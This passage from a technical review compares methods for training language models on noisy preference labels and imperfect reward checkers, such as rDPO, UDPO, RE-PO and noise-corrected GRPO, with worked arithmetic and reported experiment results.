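Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb film reviews. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 tokens of a review and trained it to continue the review positively, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They generated four continuations per opening and kept only the pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 pairs after flipping 40 percent of the labels at random.

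After 1,000 training steps, rDPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88, and cDPO reached 0.83. When the researchers trained reward models and used them for reinforcement learning, the mean reward was 0.94 with the robust loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.78 without correction. Label smoothing therefore helped the reward model even though it hurt DPO.

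This is a favourable test for rDPO. The flips were uniform, as the method assumes, and the researchers knew how many labels they had flipped. They also dropped the close pairs, where real raters are most likely to disagree.

The rDPO experiments on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, whose real error rate is unknown, tested flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The results below use 0.1 because it gave the highest accuracy on part of the test set. With GPT-2 Large, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 24.3 percent over the starting model, compared with 22.2 percent for DPO and 18.3 percent for cDPO. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the improvements were 51.2 percent for rDPO, 45.8 percent for DPO and 39.2 percent for cDPO.

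Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on the helpfulness part of the same data and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. They flipped 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels, on top of the errors already there. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting version on 1,000 test prompts. The researchers tested reward models by having them choose the best of 20 responses. The table gives the win rates in percent for Llama 3.2 3B, where cRM and rRM are reward models trained with the cDPO and rDPO losses.

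| Method | Helpful, +0% | +20% | +40% | TL;DR, +0% | +20% | +40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |
| Reward model, uncorrected | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| cRM | 80.7 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 69.9 |
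| rRM | 79.9 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 68.6 |
| URM | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |

Both corrections improved DPO a lot, and the differences between them were small. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 85 percent has a margin of error of about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The gap was wider with a smaller model, Qwen 3 1.7B, where UDPO averaged 79.4 percent and rDPO 74.5. For reward models, only the forward loss clearly improved results on TL;DR.

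Some of the improvement may have little to do with wrong labels. On TL;DR without added flips, rDPO beat DPO by 13.7 points. IPO, a loss that pulls every margin towards a fixed target and contains no flip rate, did just as well, with a win rate of 86.5 percent. This suggests that DPO was overfitting and that any restraint on the margins could have helped. Adding 20 percent flips to the helpfulness data appeared to raise IPO's win rate from 85.6 to 89.3 percent, so results probably vary by several points from run to run.

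Independent tests of rDPO have been less encouraging. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave rDPO the exact share of labels they had flipped. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 20,000 pairs and averaged the win rates over ten sets of generated responses. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, rDPO won 79.7 percent of comparisons on the helpful-harmless data and DPO won 79.6 percent. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written judgements, rDPO won 55.2 percent and DPO won 55.5 percent.

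Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also included rDPO in a comparison without added label flips. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate was about the same after training with rDPO (28.1 percent) as with DPO (28.5 percent). Llama 3 8B's was lower with rDPO (37.3 percent) than with DPO (40.8 percent).

The flip rate that Nishimori and colleagues supplied covered only the flips they had added. If 15 percent of the helpful-harmless labels were already wrong, as an AI audit of the dataset suggested, then flipping 20 percent of all labels at random would make 29 percent of them wrong (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2). A correction assuming 20 percent would be too weak, though it should still have moved the margins in the right direction.

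A more likely reason for the lack of improvement is that uniform flips shrink margins without changing which response wins. For DPO, doubling the target margin has about the same effect as halving β, since the policy's log probability ratio is Δ/β. Nishimori and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout, and Wang and colleagues fixed it for each dataset, so neither study shows whether a better β would have helped uncorrected DPO as much as noise correction did.

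### Assuming too high a flip rate

Wang and colleagues say that overestimating the flip rate is harmless with their losses. They prove that the loss still leads to the correct solution if the real rate is no higher than the assumed one. They recommend that practitioners use a = 0.8, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.44.

The proof relies on the assumption that the true preference is certain. If A is always truly better than B, the ideal margin is infinite, so overestimating the flip rate cannot increase it. With a true flip rate of 0.20, A is labeled better 80 percent of the time, and any assumed rate from 0.20 up to one half makes the ideal margin infinite.

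The result changes when people really disagree. Suppose 75 percent truly prefer A and no label is wrong, but the team assumes a flip rate of 0.20. The forward loss is then smallest when

σ(Δ) = (0.75 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.917.

The learned margin is log 11 = 2.40 instead of log 3 = 1.10. The model still ranks A above B, but by more than twice the correct amount. With the recommended a = 0.8, the margin becomes infinite as soon as observed agreement reaches 1/(1 + a), or 55.6 percent, so the model would learn even a real 60–40 split as a certain preference.

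This is harmless if the true label is the majority verdict, but not if the model should reflect how divided opinion is. The same overestimate would also distort rDPO, which learns a probability of 0.917 at 75 percent observed agreement. At 85 percent, where the formula gives a probability of 1.08, the rDPO loss has no minimum. Its average upward push on the margin weakens as the margin grows but stays above 0.083, so the margin keeps growing.

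The effect of an inflated margin depends on how the team uses the scores. Choosing the best of 20 responses depends only on the order of their scores, but reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the reference model also depends on the gaps between them. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy would multiply the reference model's odds of A over B by 3 if the margin were correct and by 11 if it were inflated. With β = 0.5, the factors would be 9 and 121.

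Wang and colleagues' tests of reward models could not reveal inflated margins. Most used best-of-20, which picks the highest-scoring of 20 answers and so depends only on their order. Another used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and, in its standard form, divides their rewards by their spread. With two answers per prompt, as in this test, only the order matters. URM ranked answers better than an uncorrected reward model, with win rates of 60.3 percent against 55.0 percent without added flips, and 56.5 percent against 48.5 percent with 40 percent flips.

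The tuned values of a were also too high to serve as estimates of the noise. Even on the original data, the search covered only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to flip rates of 29, 38 and 44 percent. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had found that a rate of 10 percent worked best for rDPO on data from the same source. Which setting produces good outputs evidently depends on the loss and the training procedure as well as on how many labels are wrong.

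### Methods that need no measured rate

Symmetric losses avoid the flip rate by satisfying ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) = K, where K is a constant. Random flips then change the average loss for a pair to

(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) + ε [K − ℓ(Δ)] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(Δ) + εK.

Some losses, such as the sigmoid loss ℓ(Δ) = σ(−Δ), keep their minimum in the same place for every flip rate ε below one half. Nishimori and colleagues prove that losses with this property recover the correct order of responses, but not the size of the gaps between them. On pairs of handwritten digits with 40 percent of labels flipped, a model picked the larger digit 68.8 percent of the time when trained with the sigmoid loss and 58.3 percent with the usual logistic loss. In their language model tests at the same noise level, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on the helpful-harmless data and by 5.2 on UltraFeedback.

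The forward loss approaches the sigmoid loss as the assumed flip rate approaches one half. At a = 0.8, its gradient is between 0.20 and 0.25 times that of the sigmoid loss at every margin. UDPO with the recommended setting is therefore close to a method that uses no flip rate, which helps to explain its tolerance of high noise and its exaggerated margins. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies the loss by a constant, about 18 at this setting, to restore the usual step size.

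ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, combines the logistic and sigmoid losses and filters out suspicious pairs. Nishimori and colleagues tested only the combined loss, which did about as well as the sigmoid loss on the helpful-harmless data and slightly worse on UltraFeedback at high noise. Dr.DPO uses distributionally robust optimisation to reduce the influence of pairs with unusually high losses. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the helpfulness and TL;DR data with Llama 3.2 3B, Dr.DPO averaged 85.3 percent, against 85.9 for UDPO. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 65.8 percent, close to the 65.4 of ordinary DPO. Both ROPO and Dr.DPO still have settings that need tuning.

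RE-PO estimates the flip rate ε during training by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current model and flip rate to calculate the probability that each label is correct, which also appears in the gradient of the forward loss. The second trains the model with these probabilities as weights and sets the new estimate of label reliability, 1 − ε, to their average. If the dataset records who made each label, RE-PO can estimate a separate reliability for each annotator.

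Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true reliability from any starting value if the model's preference probabilities are already exactly right. In practice, the model is still learning those probabilities, and if it is confidently wrong, it will treat correct labels as errors. The researchers acknowledge this risk, though in a test with added noise their estimates stayed close to reliabilities calculated from GPT-4o's labels.

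On AlpacaEval 2, adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for Mistral 7B and from 40.8 to 44.1 percent for Llama 3 8B. The Mistral result was 35.5 percent with a starting reliability of 0.9, but 30.9 with 0.99 and 31.1 with 0.75. All three beat DPO, but the starting value should have mattered less if the estimates had quickly settled on the same reliability.

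### What a trusted subset adds

Noisy labels alone don't show how much of the disagreement is error, so RE-PO can separate flips from real differences of opinion only as far as the rest of the data and the model's assumptions allow. Verified labels provide direct evidence of how much is error.

A measured rate also limits the error in the margins. In the earlier example, 1,000 verified pairs gave ε = 0.20 ± 0.025. For a pair with a true margin of 2.20, the forward loss would then produce a margin between about 1.9 and 2.7. A search over rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would instead produce margins for that pair ranging from 1.4 at a rate of 0.1 to infinity at 0.4. If the team chooses the flip rate by win rate, it may pick one that happens to suit its learning rate or its AI judge.

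The team can then check the margins on verified pairs that it used for neither estimation nor training. Suppose the true label is one considered judgement from the population, and the corrected model gives the response it favours an average probability of 0.92 across 100 of these pairs. If the verified labels favour that response in only 75 cases, the gap of 17 points is well outside the sampling error of about 8 points. Either the assumed flip rate is too high or the model has overfitted. Pairwise accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model could rank every pair correctly and still be far too confident.

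In the experiments described here, the researchers injected the flips themselves, tuned the rate or let the model estimate it. None of them measured ε on a verified sample of the real data before training, so the experiments don't test this procedure. The results show that the corrected losses can work when the noise has the assumed form, but not how much a measured rate improves a policy trained on ordinary preference data.

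## Correcting binary rewards during reinforcement learning

When labels serve directly as rewards, the policy answers each prompt several times during training, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 for good or 0 for bad. The checker may be a program that compares a mathematical result with a stored one, a set of software tests or an AI judge. If its false positive rate ρ0 and false negative rate ρ1 are constant, its errors don't alter the average direction of training, so correcting for them changes much less than in classification.

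### The corrected rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018), by Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li, brought the backward correction to reinforcement learning. The method replaces the observed rewards with surrogates, C⁻¹R, where R is a column of the possible rewards and the confusion matrix C is the same as the transition matrix T. Continuous rewards must first be divided into intervals. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but leave a larger matrix to estimate. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) generalises the matrix so that noisy rewards can stay continuous.

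Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted the idea to language models with binary rewards. Their backward correction is

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

In the running example, with ρ0 = 0.25 and ρ1 = 0.10, the corrected reward is 0.75/0.65 = 1.154 for an observed "good" and −0.25/0.65 = −0.385 for an observed "bad". The average corrected reward is then 0.9 × 1.154 − 0.1 × 0.385 = 1 for a truly good output and 0.25 × 1.154 − 0.75 × 0.385 = 0 for a truly bad one.

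Their forward correction avoids the division by replacing the reward with a weight of ρ1 for an observed "good" and ρ1 − 1 for an observed "bad", here 0.10 and −0.90. Despite its name, it doesn't pass any predictions through T. It also doesn't use ρ0, so a team with a rule-based checker needs to measure only ρ1, the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers.

| | Observed good | Observed bad | Average, truly good | Average, truly bad | Difference between averages |
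|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| **Backward** | 1.154 | −0.385 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Forward** | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.65 |

### Why the uncorrected gradient already points the right way

Let G be the gradient of an output's log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that output more likely. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, multiplies each output's G by its reward and averages over outputs. The average of G alone is zero because the outputs' probabilities always sum to one. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the average step unchanged.

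An output with true reward R* has an average observed reward of ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)R*. If errors depend only on the true label, the average step with uncorrected rewards is

E[observed reward × G] = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) E[R*G] + ρ0 E[G]

= (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) E[R*G].

This gradient points in the same direction as the clean gradient but is 65 percent as long. False positives reward bad outputs, but they raise the average reward of all bad outputs equally, and good outputs still earn more on average.

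Both corrections only shift or rescale the observed reward. The backward version subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.65, which restores the gradient's full length. The forward version subtracts 0.90 and leaves the length at 65 percent. Cai and colleagues prove that the forward weights give the right gradient direction when ρ1 is correct, but their proof works with any number in place of ρ1. Setting it to 1 gives weights of 1 and 0, which are the uncorrected rewards. They acknowledge in an appendix that a constant shift has no effect on average in this basic setting.

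This argument requires binary rewards. Suppose a checker scores outputs 0, 1 or 2, and records 60 percent of the true 2s as 0 but makes no other mistakes. The best outputs then average 0.8, less than the 1 earned by mediocre ones, so uncorrected training would favour mediocre outputs. Replacing the recorded scores with surrogate rewards of 0, 1 and 5 restores the right order. Correcting with the confusion matrix can therefore change what the policy learns from rating scales, but not from binary labels with constant flip rates.

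### Variance, baselines and the KL penalty

A constant shift can still change the variance of individual steps, so reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from the reward. If G is about equally long for good and bad outputs, this variance is roughly proportional to the average squared reward after the subtraction. The table gives this average for two prompts in the running example.

| Constant subtracted from the observed reward | 60% of outputs truly good | 10% of outputs truly good |
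|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 (backward, before dividing) | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 (forward) | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Mean observed reward for the prompt | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The corrections can therefore reduce variance compared with raw rewards, but an ordinary baseline does at least as well on both prompts and doesn't require error rates. The forward correction's fixed baseline works well on prompts where the checker accepts most outputs, but badly on hard ones.

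Cai and colleagues say that dividing by a small 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 inflates the variance of the backward correction, but as with rDPO, the division enlarges the useful signal by the same factor. The harm comes from the noise itself, which removes information that no shift or rescaling of the rewards can recover. Even with the best constant baseline, estimating the direction as well as with clean rewards takes about 2.3 times as many outputs on the easier prompt and 5.7 times as many on the harder one.

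Restoring the gradient's length does matter when training includes a KL penalty. The uncorrected objective is

0.65 × (average true reward) + 0.25 − β × KL,

which has the same solution as the clean objective with β divided by 0.65. Noise therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model than the team intended. With β = 0.5 and a reference model that writes good and bad outputs equally often, the best policy is right 88 percent of the time with clean rewards and 79 percent with noisy ones. The backward correction removes this difference, but so does multiplying β by 0.65. The penalty in the experiments by Cai and colleagues was tiny, with β = 0.001, so a change of this size should have made little difference to the best attainable policy.

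### How GRPO cancels the correction

Many teams train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the mean reward for a group of answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, replaces the reward in the gradient.

Suppose the checker accepts five of eight outputs. The uncorrected rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so each accepted output has an advantage of 0.375/0.484 = 0.77 and each rejected output has an advantage of −1.29. The backward rewards have a mean of 0.577 and a standard deviation of 0.745, but they give the same advantages, as do the forward weights. This is because subtracting the mean removes any shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scale. Feeding corrected rewards to a standard GRPO program is therefore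 equivalent to using the uncorrected ones, apart from a negligible effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, cancels the forward correction completely but keeps the backward correction's factor of 1.54.

Cai and colleagues identify this problem and avoid it by replacing the advantage directly with the corrected values. For the backward correction, they subtract the mean of the other outputs in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale. For the forward correction, they subtract nothing by default. These choices change the algorithm in ways largely unrelated to error rates.

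With the scale set to 1, the backward version gives the five accepted outputs 0.66 each and the three rejected ones −1.10. Both values are 0.85 times the GRPO advantage, so the two methods push in the same direction within the group. They differ in how much weight each group gets. When the checker accepts only one of eight outputs, the backward version gives that output an advantage of 1.54, which is 0.58 times GRPO's 2.65. Standard GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to groups where nearly all outputs get the same label, and in those groups the one differing label may well be wrong.

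The forward version departs further from GRPO. If the checker rejects all eight outputs, every GRPO advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The forward version instead gives all eight a weight of −0.90, making them less likely. It can also affect output length, because the implementation divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens. A constant shift in the weights then no longer averages to zero, and a negative shift makes longer outputs more likely. On a prompt where the checker accepts 30 percent of outputs, the forward weights average −0.60, so they should encourage longer answers even if length is unrelated to correctness.

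*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead corrects the rewards with the estimated rates, then divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. The corrected gradient is exactly unbiased for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't need this estimate. For standard GRPO, the gradient is approximate, and the program has to clip negative variance estimates. Negative estimates can easily occur in small groups. If the checker accepts one of eight outputs in the running example, the estimated share of good outputs is (0.125 − 0.25)/0.65, or −19 percent.

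### Experiments with added errors

Cai and colleagues trained small language models on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, and tested them on six benchmarks. They report pass@1, the share of sampled answers that are correct, and pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, both corrections beat uncorrected training for the Qwen and Llama models and came close to training with clean rewards.

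The uncorrected models also got worse at other tasks. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent after uncorrected training, but was 73.8 percent with the backward correction and 74.2 percent with the forward correction. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its accuracy fell from 60.7 to 50.0 percent without correction and stayed near 61 percent with either correction.

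To test the effect of wrong rates, the researchers kept the real error rates fixed and gave the algorithms estimates up to 0.1 too low or too high. The forward correction's results hardly changed. The backward correction did well when the estimates were too low and worse when they were too high. With a baseline taken from the same group, wrong estimates change only the scale of the backward rewards, which ranges from 1.25 to 1.67 instead of the correct 1.43. The worse results with high estimates therefore seem more likely to come from larger steps or variation between runs than from a failure to remove bias.

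Another test violated the assumption that the checker's error rates are constant. The checker wrongly accepted 20 percent of incorrect answers. It rejected 5 percent of correct answers in "low-risk" formats and 45 percent in "high-risk" ones, such as decimals. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 39.7 |
| Uncorrected noisy rewards | 17.6 | 35.4 |
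| Backward correction | 31.2 | 43.0 |
| Forward correction | 31.9 | 43.6 |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives 20.4 for the uncorrected run and 31.2 for the forward correction, probably from an earlier version of the paper. Correcting adds more than ten points on either set of figures.

### What produced the gains

Removing bias from the rewards is unlikely to explain gains this large. In the format test, correct answers earn an average observed reward of 0.95 or 0.55, depending on their format, and wrong answers earn 0.20. Correct answers earn more than wrong ones in either case, so the uncorrected policy should have improved at mathematics while also learning to prefer the low-risk formats. Applying the same shift and scale to every reward can't change these relative rewards, so the corrected policies had the same incentives.

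The uncorrected runs also left the models worse than they started, both in mathematics and on unrelated tests. Slow learning can't explain this, because it would have left them close to their starting point. The runs may have been unstable, with noisy steps damaging abilities the models already had. The corrected runs used different baselines and scales, which could have prevented the damage.

Dividing by the standard deviation is one possible cause. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, a perfect checker produces no gradient. A checker that rejects 10 percent of correct answers has a 57 percent chance of rejecting at least one of the eight, and a single rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65. The resulting updates cancel on average but add a lot of variance. However, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) reports that dropping the division made little difference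 when rewards were accurate. Dr. GRPO, which drops it, beat standard GRPO by 0.3 and 1.8 points in two runs, about the usual variation between runs.

Other training settings can matter more than this. *Noise-corrected GRPO* originally trained its models without ratio clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far each update can change an output's probability. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered those models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, but that restoring clipping in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points. Clipping also treats positive and negative advantages differently, so shifting the reward can affect training when clipping is used. Cai and colleagues mention clipping and length normalisation as reasons why their fixed baseline may matter in practice.

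An uncorrected run with the same baseline and scale as the corrected ones would separate these explanations. Cai and colleagues list five conditions for their synthetic test (no training, clean rewards, uncorrected noisy rewards and the two corrections). None of them is this control, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the error rates. A simple control for the forward correction would subtract 0.5 or 0.7 from every observed reward instead of 1 − ρ1. The flat results with misspecified rates suggest that this would work about as well as the correction.

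The choice of model also makes the results harder to interpret. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The format test used a smaller model from the same family, so part of the 11-point improvement over no training may come from abilities that almost any stable training would bring out.

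*Noise-corrected GRPO* comes closest to the trusted-subset procedure, because it estimated the flip rates of real reward models on a labelled calibration set. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics. One of these reward models, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0 percent of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones, so its divisor was 0.59.

### Whether constant noise only slows learning

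Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with constant error rates and found that the sign of 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 decides the outcome. If it is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero; if it is negative, wrong answers take over; and at exactly zero there is no systematic change. They derive an equation for the share of wrong answers w:

dw/dt = −η × [(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)/s] × w²(1 − w)²,

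where η is the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the observed rewards. As long as the divisor is positive, noise changes only how long learning takes. The model leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and it assumes that the policy sometimes gets each problem right.

The delay can still be long. With clean rewards, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t². With any false negatives, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so halving the remaining errors requires doubling the total training time instead of multiplying it by 1.4. This happens because GRPO normally gives rare errors more weight as the standard deviation of the rewards approaches zero, but false negatives keep it from getting that small.

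They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs under different amounts of noise, and the model switched from learning to unlearning near a divisor of zero, as predicted. But training lasted only two passes through the data, so slower learning produced a worse final model. At a divisor of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. A KL penalty can also make the drop in performance permanent, because the policy settles at a point that depends on the divisor.

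Hou tested symmetric flips on school mathematics with the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Clean rewards raised accuracy from 18.3 to 44.4 percent. With 10 percent of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1 and 45.9 percent, so the noise did not clearly reduce accuracy. With 30 percent flipped, two runs achieved 61 and 83 percent of the clean improvement at an intermediate checkpoint. Using the same noisy verdicts to pick the best of 32 answers was much less successful, keeping 57 percent of the possible improvement at 10 percent flips and 14 percent at 30 percent flips. This is because a single wrong verdict can decide which answer is picked, while training averages over thousands of verdicts.

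Hou's explanation for this robustness, that GRPO's normalisation exactly cancels the shrinkage caused by flips, is partly mistaken. Normalisation would cancel a rescaling of the observed rewards, but flipped rewards are still 0s and 1s, and their standard deviation s does not shrink with the signal. By the formula of Rad and colleagues, the average gap between the advantages of good and bad outputs is (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)/s. In the running example, noise reduces this gap from 2.04 to 1.35 when 60 percent of outputs are good, and from 3.33 to 1.40 when 10 percent are. Hou used the Adam optimiser, whose updates are largely insensitive to the overall size of the gradient, and this probably hides some of the reduction. But Adam can't correct for noise weakening the signal more on hard prompts than on easy ones.

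How the errors are spread across outputs also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped the rewards of entire groups. For Qwen3 8B, the final evaluation score stayed within one percentage point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20 percent and fell by 2.0 points at 30 percent. Gupta and Joshi report that when the same study flipped individual rewards, a rate of 10 percent lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When all the rewards in a group are equal, individual flips create differences between them, while flipping the whole group keeps them equal and so still produces no gradient.

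Natural errors can be equally mild. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programs that incomplete software tests wrongly accept. In one comparison, these programs became slightly rarer during training, as the theory predicts for a positive divisor. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30 percent flips, although a divisor of 0.4 should only have slowed training.

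The correction fails most clearly when the reference answers are wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced half of the reference answers to mathematics problems with a model's wrong answers. On such a problem, the checker rejects every correct answer and rewards one particular wrong one, so the gradient for that problem points the wrong way however the rewards are shifted or rescaled. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, yet neither it nor any of the four other modified algorithms consistently beat plain GRPO by more than two points. All of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean answers.

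They found the same with human errors in a set of 600 database questions, 62 percent of which had faulty annotations. Models trained on the original annotations with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on repaired annotations. For plain GRPO, the gap was 5.7 to 12.1 points.

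## Testing whether one flip rate fits all examples

In Zhu and Kang's experiments, no single error rate fit both the questions with wrong reference answers and the rest. Error rates can also differ between groups of preference labels. A team can check its trusted subset for such differences before applying one rate to the whole dataset.

### The assumption and why preferences strain it

Noise is instance-independent if, for every input x,

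P(observed label j | true label i, x) = P(observed label j | true label i) = T_ij.

For a preference, x is the prompt with its two responses, and the condition becomes ε(x) = ε. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write the general case in *When Human Preferences Flip* by replacing ε with ε(x) in the mixture formula for observed preferences.

Whether the condition holds can depend on how the true label is defined. If it is the majority verdict, close pairs have more errors even when no rater slips, because the flip rate is 0.05 when opinion splits 95–5 and 0.25 when it splits 75–25. If the true label is instead the rater's own considered choice, only slips count as errors, and these might be equally common on both pairs.

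The rate of slips probably varies between examples too. *CleanRM* contrasts two examples. In the first, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and a response changes the time to 2 PM, which few raters will accept. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers reassurance, so the choice depends on what a rater values.

### Earlier tests on image labels

Researchers have rejected instance-independence, the assumption that label errors depend only on the true class, for two well-known image datasets. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) tested Clothing1M, whose noisy labels come from text on shopping websites. Under this assumption, nobody could predict from the pictures which jackets had the wrong label, and any classifier's predictions would differ from at least 38.2 percent of the noisy labels. The researchers trained a network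 on half of the million images, and its predictions differed from only 16.1 percent of the labels on the other half. They put the probability of this result under the assumption below 10^−21250. The calculation treats the estimated transition matrix as exact, but errors in the matrix are unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. The gap means that for at least 22 percent of the images, the network predicted the incorrect label that the image had been given.

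In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, three workers per image. About 18 percent of the individual labels were wrong. The researchers divided each true class into five clusters of similar images and counted how often each wrong label occurred in each cluster. They also generated artificial errors with the same overall flip rates between classes. The human error rates differed from the artificial ones by far more than repeating the clustering could explain (p = 1.8 × 10^−36). The p-value is probably too small, because ten repetitions of the test reused the same labels.

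The difference affected training. On CIFAR-10, models trained with forward correction were 4.3 to 7.1 percentage points less accurate with the human labels than with artificial errors drawn from the same matrix. On the human labels, forward correction improved accuracy by at most 2.1 points over no correction, and it reduced accuracy by 0.3 points on one of the five label sets. On CIFAR-100, human and artificial errors reduced accuracy by almost the same amount.

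### Three ways for error rates to vary

Flip rates can vary without depending on the content of a pair. Suppose one rater errs on 5 percent of pairs and another on 35 percent, and the team assigns pairs to them at random. Every pair then has a 20 percent chance of an error, so ε = 0.20 is correct for all of them. Recording who labelled each pair would still help, because the more accurate rater's labels should get more weight. On evenly split pairs, this would help about as much as collecting 25 percent more data.

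Repeated runs of one AI judge can come close to this pattern. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models redraw scientific figures as slides, GPT-5.4 scored 10,000 results three times. The scores for a single result had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points out of 100, but no system's average moved by more than 0.4 points. Differences between groups of people are harder to interpret. Jha found that crowd workers and experts ranked six models identically despite many disagreements over single pairs. Random variation would produce this result, but a comparison of six models could easily miss a bias that affects them all about equally. If specialists label the science questions and crowd workers label the rest, differences between raters will also appear as differences between subjects.

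Flip rates can also rise with ambiguity. The *ReFigBench* judge agreed with people on 46.7 percent of pairs when its two scores were less than 2 points apart, and on 87.0 percent when they were at least 10 apart. Some of the disagreement on close pairs is surely a matter of opinion, since two people agreed only 59.1 percent of the time. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), AI judges with a basic prompt classified 98.1 percent of clear items correctly and 61.8 percent of ambiguous ones. With a longer prompt, 87 percent of the errors on clear items were too strict, while 72 percent of those on ambiguous items were too lenient. For pointwise labels, ρ0 and ρ1 can therefore change differently with ambiguity.

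Ambiguity sometimes has only a small effect. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared one annotator's choices in HelpSteer3 with those of the others. Agreement was only 3.65 points higher where the others had expressed strong preferences.

Finally, errors can favour outputs with a particular feature. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests AI judges with wrong answers in a confident tone, such as "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously", alongside plainly worded correct ones. A judge that rewards confidence will make few errors when the confident answer is right and many when it is wrong. Formatting can have the same effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of five AI judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

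Better judges reduce these biases but don't remove them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added innocuous padding to responses and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the much older GPT-4o.

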